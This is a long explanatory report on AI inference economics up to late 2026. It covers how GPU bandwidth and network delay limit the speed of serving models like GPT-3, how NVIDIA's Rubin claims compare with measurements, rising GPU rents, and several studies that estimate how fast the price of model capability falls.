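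The specified speeds of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs fell between launch and delivery. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s per GPU, which chuanli11 (2026) calculated in *Vera Rubin NVL72* to be 2.74 times that of the previous generation. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s, or 2.4 times the previous generation's bandwidth. The specified speed of the links between GPUs also fell, from 3.6 TB/s in Hashrate Index's list of announced specifications to 3 TB/s.

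### GPT-3 on each generation

Dividing the chips' combined memory bandwidth by 350 GB, the size of GPT-3's weights, gives an upper limit on the model's speed for one user. The second and third columns below show this calculation for the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights. The last two columns use Erdil's formula, which includes network delay, to find the number of chips that gives the fastest reply. The delay is set at one microsecond per hop for every chip generation.

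| Chip | Chips needed to hold GPT-3 | Tokens per second on that many | Best number of chips for speed | Tokens per second on that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 11 | 28 | 101 | About 90 |
| A100 | 5 | 29 | 58 | About 120 |
| H100 | 5 | 48 | 42 | About 150 |
| B200 or B300 | 2 | 46 | 24 | About 210 |
| Rubin | 2 | 110 | 13 | About 290 |
| Google Ironwood | 2 | 42 | 25 | About 200 |

Two B200s can now do the work of five H100s at a slightly lower speed, because each B200 has to read a much larger share of the weights.

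From the V100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 21-fold, but the highest possible speed only roughly tripled. Faster memory doesn't reduce the delay between chips, which takes up most of the time once a dozen or more chips share the work. Erdil concludes that network delay constrains large-scale inference more than memory bandwidth does.

### Arithmetic grew faster than bandwidth

The B300 does 16-bit arithmetic 20 times as fast as the V100 did, but its memory bandwidth is only nine times as high. With 4-bit numbers, it does 120 times as many operations per second as the V100 did at 16 bits.

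Prefill gets most of this benefit. At their rated speeds, one V100 would take 5.7 seconds to do the arithmetic for a full-length GPT-3 prompt, and one Rubin 0.18 seconds. Decode for a few users gets almost none, because the arithmetic units were already waiting for the weights from memory.

An operator can use the extra arithmetic in decode only by serving more people at once, so small services gained less from new chips than large ones did. The critical batch size is the number of requests at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. For 16-bit weights, it rose from about 140 on the V100 to 300 on the H100 and 310 on the B300. It drops to about 210 on Rubin, because bandwidth grew more than 16-bit arithmetic. If both the weights and the arithmetic use 4 bits, Rubin's critical batch size is about 460.

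### Erdil's comparison of three generations

Faster chips cost more to rent, so Erdil compared GPUs at equal cost per token, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 8-bit weights. Erdil based the rents on Nebius's lowest long-term rates and assumed that a third of the price was markup.

| GPU | Rent per hour | Bandwidth for each $1 of hourly rent | Fastest possible speed for one user | GPUs needed for that speed |
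|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $0.42 | 2.1 TB/s | 105 tokens per second | 102 |
| A100 | $1.50 | 1.4 TB/s | 132 tokens per second | 32 |
| H100 | $2.10 | 1.6 TB/s | 152 tokens per second | 24 |

Erdil found that, across a wide range of speeds, each new generation of GPUs gave users about 25% more tokens per second at the same cost per token, using half as many GPUs.

A gain of 25% is small for chips released two or more years apart. The third column, which is not part of Erdil's study, helps explain why. An H100 reads memory almost four times as fast as a V100 but cost five times as much to rent, so it provided less bandwidth per dollar. The newer chips still did better mainly because fewer of them had to exchange messages, and because they do 8-bit arithmetic faster.

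The method also makes progress look slower than it was, because Erdil used rents from a single period, when the V100 was about seven years old. Owners of old chips have to lower their rents until customers find the chips worth using, so old and new chips will always look fairly close in value. A customer in 2018 could not have rented a V100 for 42 cents an hour. Erdil's result shows only how much an operator gains by choosing a newer chip over an older one on the same day.

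### Why NVIDIA's figures are so much larger

NVIDIA claims that Rubin cuts the cost per million tokens to a tenth of what it was on the first Blackwell racks. The comparison uses Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. NVIDIA also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt of power. An NVIDIA data sheet gives the same factor for eight-GPU servers, with prompts and replies of 4,000 tokens each. The cloud company CoreWeave advertises a smaller gain for Rubin racks, up to five times the throughput of the first Blackwell racks.

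These numbers are hard to reconcile with the hardware at first. CUDO Compute puts a Blackwell GPU's power draw at 1,000 to 1,400 watts. Each Rubin GPU would have to produce about 16 to 23 times as many tokens as a Blackwell GPU to deliver ten times the tokens per megawatt, but its bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high.

The likely explanation is the speed at which NVIDIA makes the comparison. NVIDIA says the cost claim applies to "highly interactive" use, meaning that each user gets tokens very quickly. Near the older system's top speed, almost any improvement looks enormous. An example is GPT-3 running on two older servers, one with eight A100s and one with eight H100s. The same estimates of reading time and memory as before give the number of full-length conversations each server can handle.

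| Tokens per second promised to each user | Conversations on eight A100s | Conversations on eight H100s | H100 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| 40 | 6 | 30 | 5 times |
| 45 | 1 | 25 | 25 times |

The H100's bandwidth is 1.6 times the A100's in every row, but at 45 tokens per second the A100s spend nearly the whole step reading the weights, leaving time to read only one conversation's cache. At Erdil's rental prices, the H100 server costs 40% more but cuts the cost per token by 7% in the first row and 94% in the last. Both would be valid measurements, but a buyer whose users are content with 30 tokens per second should expect the 7% saving.

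Tom's Hardware reported NVIDIA's headline figure for arithmetic as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, five times Blackwell's speed. The figure for training was 35,000 trillion, or 3.5 times Blackwell's speed. NVIDIA marks the higher number as a sparse specification, the same kind of rating that made Paul Christiano's estimate for the A100 too optimistic by a factor of two. The Blackwell figure is for dense arithmetic, so 3.5 times is the fairer comparison.

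Some workloads do see gains well above 25%, though. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark of DeepSeek R1, moving from H100s to GB300 racks cut the cost per token about 15-fold at 40 tokens per second for each user, and 23-fold at 70. Large mixture-of-experts models like R1 benefit from 4-bit arithmetic and faster links between many chips. Erdil tested a dense model small enough to fit on one server, using chips without either feature.

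### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

In a standard server, NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections join eight GPUs, and a slower network joins the servers. The GB200, GB300 and Rubin racks extend the fast connections to 72 GPUs, using switches that let any GPU exchange data with any other. A GPU still reads its own memory more than six times as fast as it can exchange data over NVLink, so CoreWeave slightly overstates the effect when it describes this as "turning the rack into a single GPU".

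A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough for 59 copies of GPT-3's weights at 16 bits. Even DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up only about 0.85 TB at roughly 4 bits per weight. Few models need a whole rack to fit, so the main reason to spread a model over so many GPUs is speed, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

Operators usually place different experts on different GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. In each such layer, a GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and then receives the results. Erdil gives an upper limit for the data going out:

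data sent = experts used per token × model width × tokens × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight such experts in 58 of its layers. At one byte per number and 100 tokens per GPU, each GPU transfers up to 5.7 MB per layer in each direction. The network between H100 servers carries 50 GB per second for each GPU, so these transfers could add 13 milliseconds to every decode step. In a Blackwell rack, where NVLink carries 900 GB per second each way, they would add about 0.7 milliseconds.

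A service that gives each user 20 tokens per second can tolerate a 13-millisecond delay, but at 100 tokens per second the entire step must take no more than 10 milliseconds. DeepSeek worked around the slow network by designing V3 so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. A rack makes that restriction much less important.

Expert parallelism also adds less communication than slicing every layer when a model is spread across more GPUs. Erdil notes that once there are more GPUs than experts used per token, adding GPUs hardly increases the data exchanged, because each token still goes to the same number of experts.

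Racks are much harder to install than single servers. According to CUDO Compute's figure, the GPUs in one Rubin rack draw 166 kilowatts, compared with 3.2 kilowatts for the eight GPUs in an A100 server. CUDO is preparing liquid-cooled datacenters for Rubin racks.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

The companies Groq and Cerebras increased speed another way, by keeping the weights in SRAM, a type of memory built into the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Reading is extremely fast because data travels a very short distance, but SRAM takes up so much space that a chip can hold little of it.

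Hashrate Index lists the Groq 3 chip with about 500 MB of memory and about 80 TB/s of bandwidth. That is four times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its memory. Cerebras gets more memory by making one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. It lists 44 GB of memory and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth for its WSE-3.

| | Rubin | Groq 3 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
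| Memory | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 44 GB |
| Time to read all of it once | 15 ms | 0.006 ms | 0.002 ms |
| Chips to hold GPT-3 at 16 bits | 2 | 700 | 8 |
| Chips to hold one full-length GPT-3 conversation | 1 | 20 | 1 |

With either design, reading the weights takes so little time that other delays limit the speed, but memory capacity is a problem. GPT-3 needs 700 Groq chips to hold its weights and 20 more for each full-length conversation. Smaller weights and caches reduce these numbers a great deal, but a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits still needs 140 chips. Pipelines, which Erdil considers rarely worthwhile on NVIDIA's GPUs, make more sense on Groq's chips because memory is so scarce.

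On-chip memory therefore suits busy services that can keep all those chips occupied and whose customers will pay extra for fast replies. It is a poor fit for long conversations or models that few people use. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq 3 chips for use alongside Rubin racks, which have plenty of memory for caches. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for selected services running trillion-parameter models, but this figure is not a measurement.

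### Scarce memory and rising rents

All the NVIDIA chips in the first table use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The few companies that make it also make the memory for phones and computers. One of them, Micron, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary memory. Making more of it therefore considerably reduces how much ordinary memory these companies can make.

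NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt datacenter has 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a total of 12 million GB of high-bandwidth memory, as much as 1.5 million phones with 8 GB each. The processors next to the GPUs can have another 30 million GB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also used in phones.

By 2026 memory was scarce. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of the available capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). The shortage raised prices for home users as well as datacenters.

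GPU rents rose too, after a period of decline. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rent for one chip fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later on. Smaller providers made the cuts, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged. Then, in spring 2026, the B200's price on the spot market, where customers rent at short notice, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. Tunguz, who reported the rise, notes that price jumps since September 2025 had come with or after major model releases. Releases are so frequent that some of this could be coincidence, but running a popular new model does add to demand for chips.

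The price of the older H200 also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15, judging by the price gap Tunguz gives. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters of GPUs as hard to rent in this market.

Nebius raised its on-demand prices again on 1 October 2026, as TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports:

| Item | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
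| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |
| Ordinary server memory, per GB | $0.0032 | $0.0045 | 41% |

The largest percentage increase was for memory. Computer hardware has normally lost most of its value by the time it is four years old, as the H100 was by then, yet the chip cost more than it had the month before. At $4.50 an hour instead of Erdil's $2, running the 405-billion-parameter Llama would cost $14.70 per million tokens instead of $6.54, with the same model, chip and software.

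Part of this increase may not last. In late 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of NVIDIA chips. On 30 November Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reported that SpaceX had cut rents for its Blackwell chips by almost 30% and that Anthropic was returning chips. Parekh also expects US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of datacenters in Southeast Asia to free up more chips in the short term. Even after the cut, SpaceX was charging about $11, more than Nebius's list price for a B300.

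## How fast the price of running a model has fallen

Few users of language models rent GPUs, whose rental prices rose for much of 2026. Most pay per million tokens, and the price for any given level of ability has fallen enormously since 2020. Published estimates of the annual fall range from about 40% to 900-fold, mainly because researchers have measured different things.

### List prices from 2020 to 2026

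The table gives the list prices of some well-known models for a million prompt tokens.

| Date | Model | Price per million prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3, full size | $60 |
| September 2022 | GPT-3, full size | $20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 |
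| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2 |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1, then $0.20 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 |

Most of these prices come from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The prices for GPT-3 in 2022 and GPT-3.5 Turbo come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports Luna's price cut. The DeepSeek price is from the company's price list, as copied in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026).

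The starting price and its date are a little uncertain. Du dates GPT-3's $60 price to June 2020, but OpenAI's first plans ranged from $40 to $80, and Epoch AI dates the $60 price to November 2021, when OpenAI dropped its waiting list. GPT-3's price also applied to output tokens, which cost more than input tokens on newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, and its output costs $3.96 per million tokens, a fifteenth of GPT-3's price.

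Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, counting only prompt tokens. With three prompt tokens for every output token, a common assumption in price comparisons, Gemini costs $0.18 per million tokens and the fall is about 330-fold. Neither figure accounts for Gemini's higher quality. It scores 88% on MMLU's exam questions, twice GPT-3's score.

Prices have not fallen as clearly for the most expensive models. In March 2026, Du found prompt prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. Du sorted models into three price tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, with no clear trend in the top, or flagship, tier. This result is hard to interpret because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5. If a company released its best model at $2, the model would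 count in the middle tier and would not lower prices in the flagship tier.

Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. A paid version's list price changed in only 3.5% of weeks, and the prices of heavily used versions rose about as often as they fell. Prices fall mainly because companies release new models that offer more for the same money. An exception came in the summer of 2026, when the three largest AI companies all cut prices within weeks of one another.

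### One market, several prices

A small invented market shows how much the choice of measure matters. In January it has only model A, and by December it also has B and C.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Score on a test | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 cent |
| B | $1 | 50% | 2,000 | 0.2 cents |
| C | $10 | 80% | 10,000 | 10 cents |

The price of the existing model has not changed. The average list price has fallen from $10 to $7. The lowest price per token for a score of 50% has fallen tenfold, but the lowest cost per task for that score has fallen only fivefold, because B generates more tokens per task. Anyone who always uses the best model now pays ten times as much per task. All of these statements are true, and each resembles a published finding.

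Price per token and cost per task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell by a factor of three, even though each token cost nearly three times as much.

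### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Epoch AI's 2025 study, by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, measured how the price per token changed at a fixed level of performance. For each of six benchmarks, they took a well-known model's score as a threshold and tracked the lowest price of any model that reached it. The lowest price for matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about tenfold a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had found a similar rate.

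The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and threshold. In Epoch AI's table, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test fell most slowly, from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, though that trend is based on only four models. The 900-fold figure extrapolates a sharp drop over a few months to a full year, and Epoch AI warned that such drops might not continue.

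A later Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), measures cost per question, so writing more tokens raises a model's measured cost. It covers about three years and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to the study's headline rate of 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

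The price of running a model that achieves a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new ability, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down.

Their best-known example comes from the fast early stage. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series answered 75% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, compared with the average of 13-fold a year.

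### Hardware, algorithms and competition

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × score + b × time

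The value of b measures how fast cost falls at a given score. The main results cover models that offered a better score or a lower cost than any earlier model, since a buyer has little reason to choose the others. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models separately. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They estimated that better hardware cuts costs by 30% a year, divided the open-weight trend by that improvement, and attributed the rest to better algorithms, a broad category that includes smaller and sparser models, better training data and more efficient serving software.

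| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The remainder roughly measures how much profit margins have shrunk. It is small for science questions and large for mathematics, so estimates of competition's effect in the same market can differ considerably depending on which type of question is used.

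The threefold figure for algorithms is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the estimate but cautions that it rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, cost on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used a different benchmark and gave estimates from about 3-fold to 12-fold for open-weight models, depending on the method.

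Du went further, concluding that hardware contributed nothing and that productivity improvements explain the whole decline. But Du counts as productivity whatever GPU prices do not explain, which mixes better software with lower margins. Both studies agree that cheaper hardware explains at most a minor part of the decline.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a margin can disappear. OpenAI charged $15 per million prompt tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55. Du takes this gap as proof that reasoning models were expensive because of market power, not cost. The gap is good evidence that o1's price was far above what a comparable service had to cost, although R1 was also a new and unusually efficient design.

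### Indexes of the whole market

Economists instead ask how the price of a typical purchase has changed. For models, as for computers, that comparison has to account for changes in quality, since a new laptop may cost as much as last year's but be much faster. A hedonic index estimates how much more buyers normally pay for extra quality and removes that amount from the change in price.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. To measure quality, Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The calculation uses logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count equally:

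change at constant quality = change in average price − (price of one unit of capability × gain in capability)

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year in natural-log units, while the gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. Adjusted for capability, the price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall of about 40%. The 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59%. A simpler index that follows each existing model's own price fell only 7% a year.

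Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but the interval for those months runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so a moderate decline remains possible.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar index for OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, but gave more weight to models that people used more. They also adjusted for speed and for the length of text a model can handle. Prices at constant quality fell 71% a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell only 17%, because they used most of the improvement to get better models instead of lower prices.

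### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main results in the same units.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token for a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score | About three years to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
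| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The studies at the top follow the cheapest suitable model, and those at the bottom follow the whole market. This difference explains only part of the gap between Zhu's 1.7-fold estimate and the 13-fold estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, their estimate for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and found falls of only 37% to 57% a year.

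The period studied and the capability level probably explain more. Zhu's data begin in 2025, after some of the steepest falls. Half the models on sale that January already exceeded the lower of Zhu's two capability levels, so the price of reaching that level was probably past the fast early stage of decline that Roodman and Bye describe. Gundlach and colleagues found the same contrast on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

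The scale used for quality also has a large effect on the estimated fall in price. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data and recalculated the index without them. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but in one version of the index the yearly fall shrank from 59% to 32%. A hedonic index depends on how far apart models are in quality, not only on their ranking, and removing the six benchmarks halved the estimated price of extra capability.

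Studies that use one benchmark at a time can also make general ability look cheaper than it is, because they may include small, low-priced models tuned for that test.

A price drop of 5- to 13-fold a year is the most relevant range for a buyer who has a well-defined task and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. The higher rates apply to new abilities. A company that keeps buying from the middle of the market has seen prices fall at a rate closer to that of the two indexes.

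### The cost of finished work

No study has established how fast the price of completed work is falling across the market. Zhu tried three versions of an index of the price per task. One fell and two rose, but none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Zhu had only one count of each model's tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to earlier months. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, too few to refute that estimate.

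*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, offers a narrower but more direct comparison. On questions that models answered fully both before 2026 and after June 2026, the median correct answer cost 5.2 cents from the older models and 3.9 cents from the newer ones. The median fell because cheaper models became able to answer correctly. For any single question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given overall score still fell sharply.

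High scores are still expensive on this test. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for the full set of 150 answers, and about 95% costs $8. The top score is 3.5 points higher and costs another $20. The top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the same price per token as Gemini 4 Argon but generates about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer.

Benchmarks also leave out the cost of checking a model's work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses pay for failed attempts, software that verifies the output and a person to approve it. The reader expects the price of reliable work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely wherever a person has to review every result, because the reviewer's wages do not fall with the price of tokens.

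### Prices and costs in 2026

The price of a model can fall without the model becoming cheaper to run, because the seller may be accepting a smaller profit or selling at a loss. Another reader asked Roodman and Bye how they accounted for AI companies' large losses, and suspected that the curve would be much flatter without subsidies.

Subsidies can explain only a limited part of a long decline in price. At 13-fold a year, a price falls 169-fold in two years. If the seller charged enough to cover its costs at the start but only half of them at the end, those costs still fell about 85-fold, or about 9-fold a year. A company can halve its price relative to its costs once or twice, but not every few months for years. Shrinking profit margins also have a limited effect, because they can shrink only to zero. Over a single year, though, either could account for a large part of the change.

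Several indexes of what businesses pay to use language models fell steeply in 2026. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, found that the average price per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and October, from $2.07 to under $1.

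These falls have several causes. OpenAI and Anthropic cut some prices, including the 80% cut to Luna. Customers also moved to cheaper models. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Silicon Data's head of research stresses a shift to open-weight models, but that can't explain much of Ramp's figure, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

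Agents also lower the average price, because most of their prompt tokens come from the cache at a reduced price. Suppose prompt tokens cost $2 per million, or 20 cents per million if cached. The average is $1.10 per million if half the tokens are cached, and 38 cents if 90% are. Going from half to 90% therefore cuts the customer's average price by about two thirds, even though the list prices stay the same.

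This helps reconcile the indexes with Zhu's finding of no decline in early 2026. Zhu used list prices, left out caching discounts and stopped in July, just before some of the largest cuts. Ramp measured what customers paid, so its figures include the effect of choosing a less capable model. A quality-adjusted index would remove that effect.

Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during the year while GPU rents rose. Providers that rent their chips must therefore have been getting more tokens from each GPU or earning less on each token. There is some evidence of higher output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity of AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work. Outsiders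 cannot tell how much of the price fall this explains without knowing the companies' serving costs.

### Does longer reasoning make AI permanently expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that recent progress has come at a lasting cost. Companies improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the approaches that work. Ord thinks this mainly teaches the model to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning, which adds to the cost of every run.

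Ord supports this with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, using 100 times as much computing power for each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If so, companies will soon find further training too expensive, and most improvement will have to come from using more computing power for each answer.

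Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that letting a model reason for longer is often the more efficient way to solve a problem it can already solve, and that training mostly unlocks harder tasks by making long outputs useful. But he disputes that the cost of solving a given problem stays high, because developers can train smaller models on a larger model's reasoning and teach models to reason more briefly, while serving software and chips keep improving. He estimates that together these changes cut the cost by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

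Ord also considers the evidence on training thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so he had to read the slopes from a few points. Another study found that a better training method more than doubled the slope, although it used far less computing power than o1 did.

Denain acknowledges several weak points in his case. Models may need to be above a minimum size to work well as general agents, which would eventually slow the decline in price. Small models trained on the output of large ones also tend to be more brittle than one would expect from their benchmark scores. He does not rely on Epoch AI's earlier range of 9- to 900-fold because it doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

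Denain and Ord are partly describing different buyers. The falling price Denain describes applies to someone with a fixed task, while the rising price Ord describes applies to someone who always needs the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching an old record fell. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI also presents the two trends as occurring together in a talk called *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

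The evidence is mixed for Ord's broader claim that progress now depends on spending more per answer. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on tests of programming and competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved those skills without requiring much more computation per answer.

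### Why total bills keep rising

A customer's bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

A lower price reduces the bill only if use does not grow enough to offset it. In November 2026, paid use of large models rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Together, these changes imply a 9% rise in spending (1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09), close to the 8% reported in the article.

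Over longer periods, use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. OpenRouter processed 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, more than 13,000 times as many. Some of this growth came from customers switching from other services, and Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the largest AI developers' revenue. Developers' spending has also risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power, for both training and inference, is growing fourfold a year.

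Tokens per task have grown with longer reasoning and the spread of agents. As tokens get cheaper, customers also use them for work that was not worth the money before. When a gain in efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total, economists call it the Jevons paradox. This is common but not inevitable, and it can stop if customers run out of uses worth the price.

Ramp saw signs of this in August and September 2026, when businesses used more tokens but their total spending stayed flat. Roytburg reports that the top 1% of Ramp's customers by spending cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but still paid about $7,200 per employee each month. Many companies had begun to steer staff towards cheaper models by default.

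## Who can run or buy capable models

A customer who buys tokens needs little more than an internet connection and a way to pay, because the provider supplies the hardware. Developers sell their strongest models only this way. But the provider sees the customer's text, decides who may use the model and can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. People who run an open-weight model on their own machine can keep their text private and use the model for as long as they like, but the machine needs enough memory. People who rent GPUs can choose the model but still depend on someone else's datacenter.

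*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is a guide for small and medium-sized firms concerned about privacy. It rules out the A100 and H100 as far too expensive for such firms and tests four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three NVIDIA gaming GPUs.

### Four levels of hardware

The table gives one open-weight model for each level of hardware in late 2026. The rents are Nebius's on-demand prices from October.

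| Hardware | Model | Parameters | Memory for the model | Tokens per second for one user | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4 E2B (Google) | About 2 billion in active use | 1.5 GB | Over 60 | A phone the user already owns |
| One gaming GPU | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 17 GB or more | 40 to 236 | $800 to $2,500 |
| One server with eight B200s | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 744 billion, 40 billion active | 744 GB at 8 bits | Roughly 40 to 70 | $68 an hour |
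| A rack with 64 B300s | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | 1.56 TB | 118 to 370 | $608 an hour |

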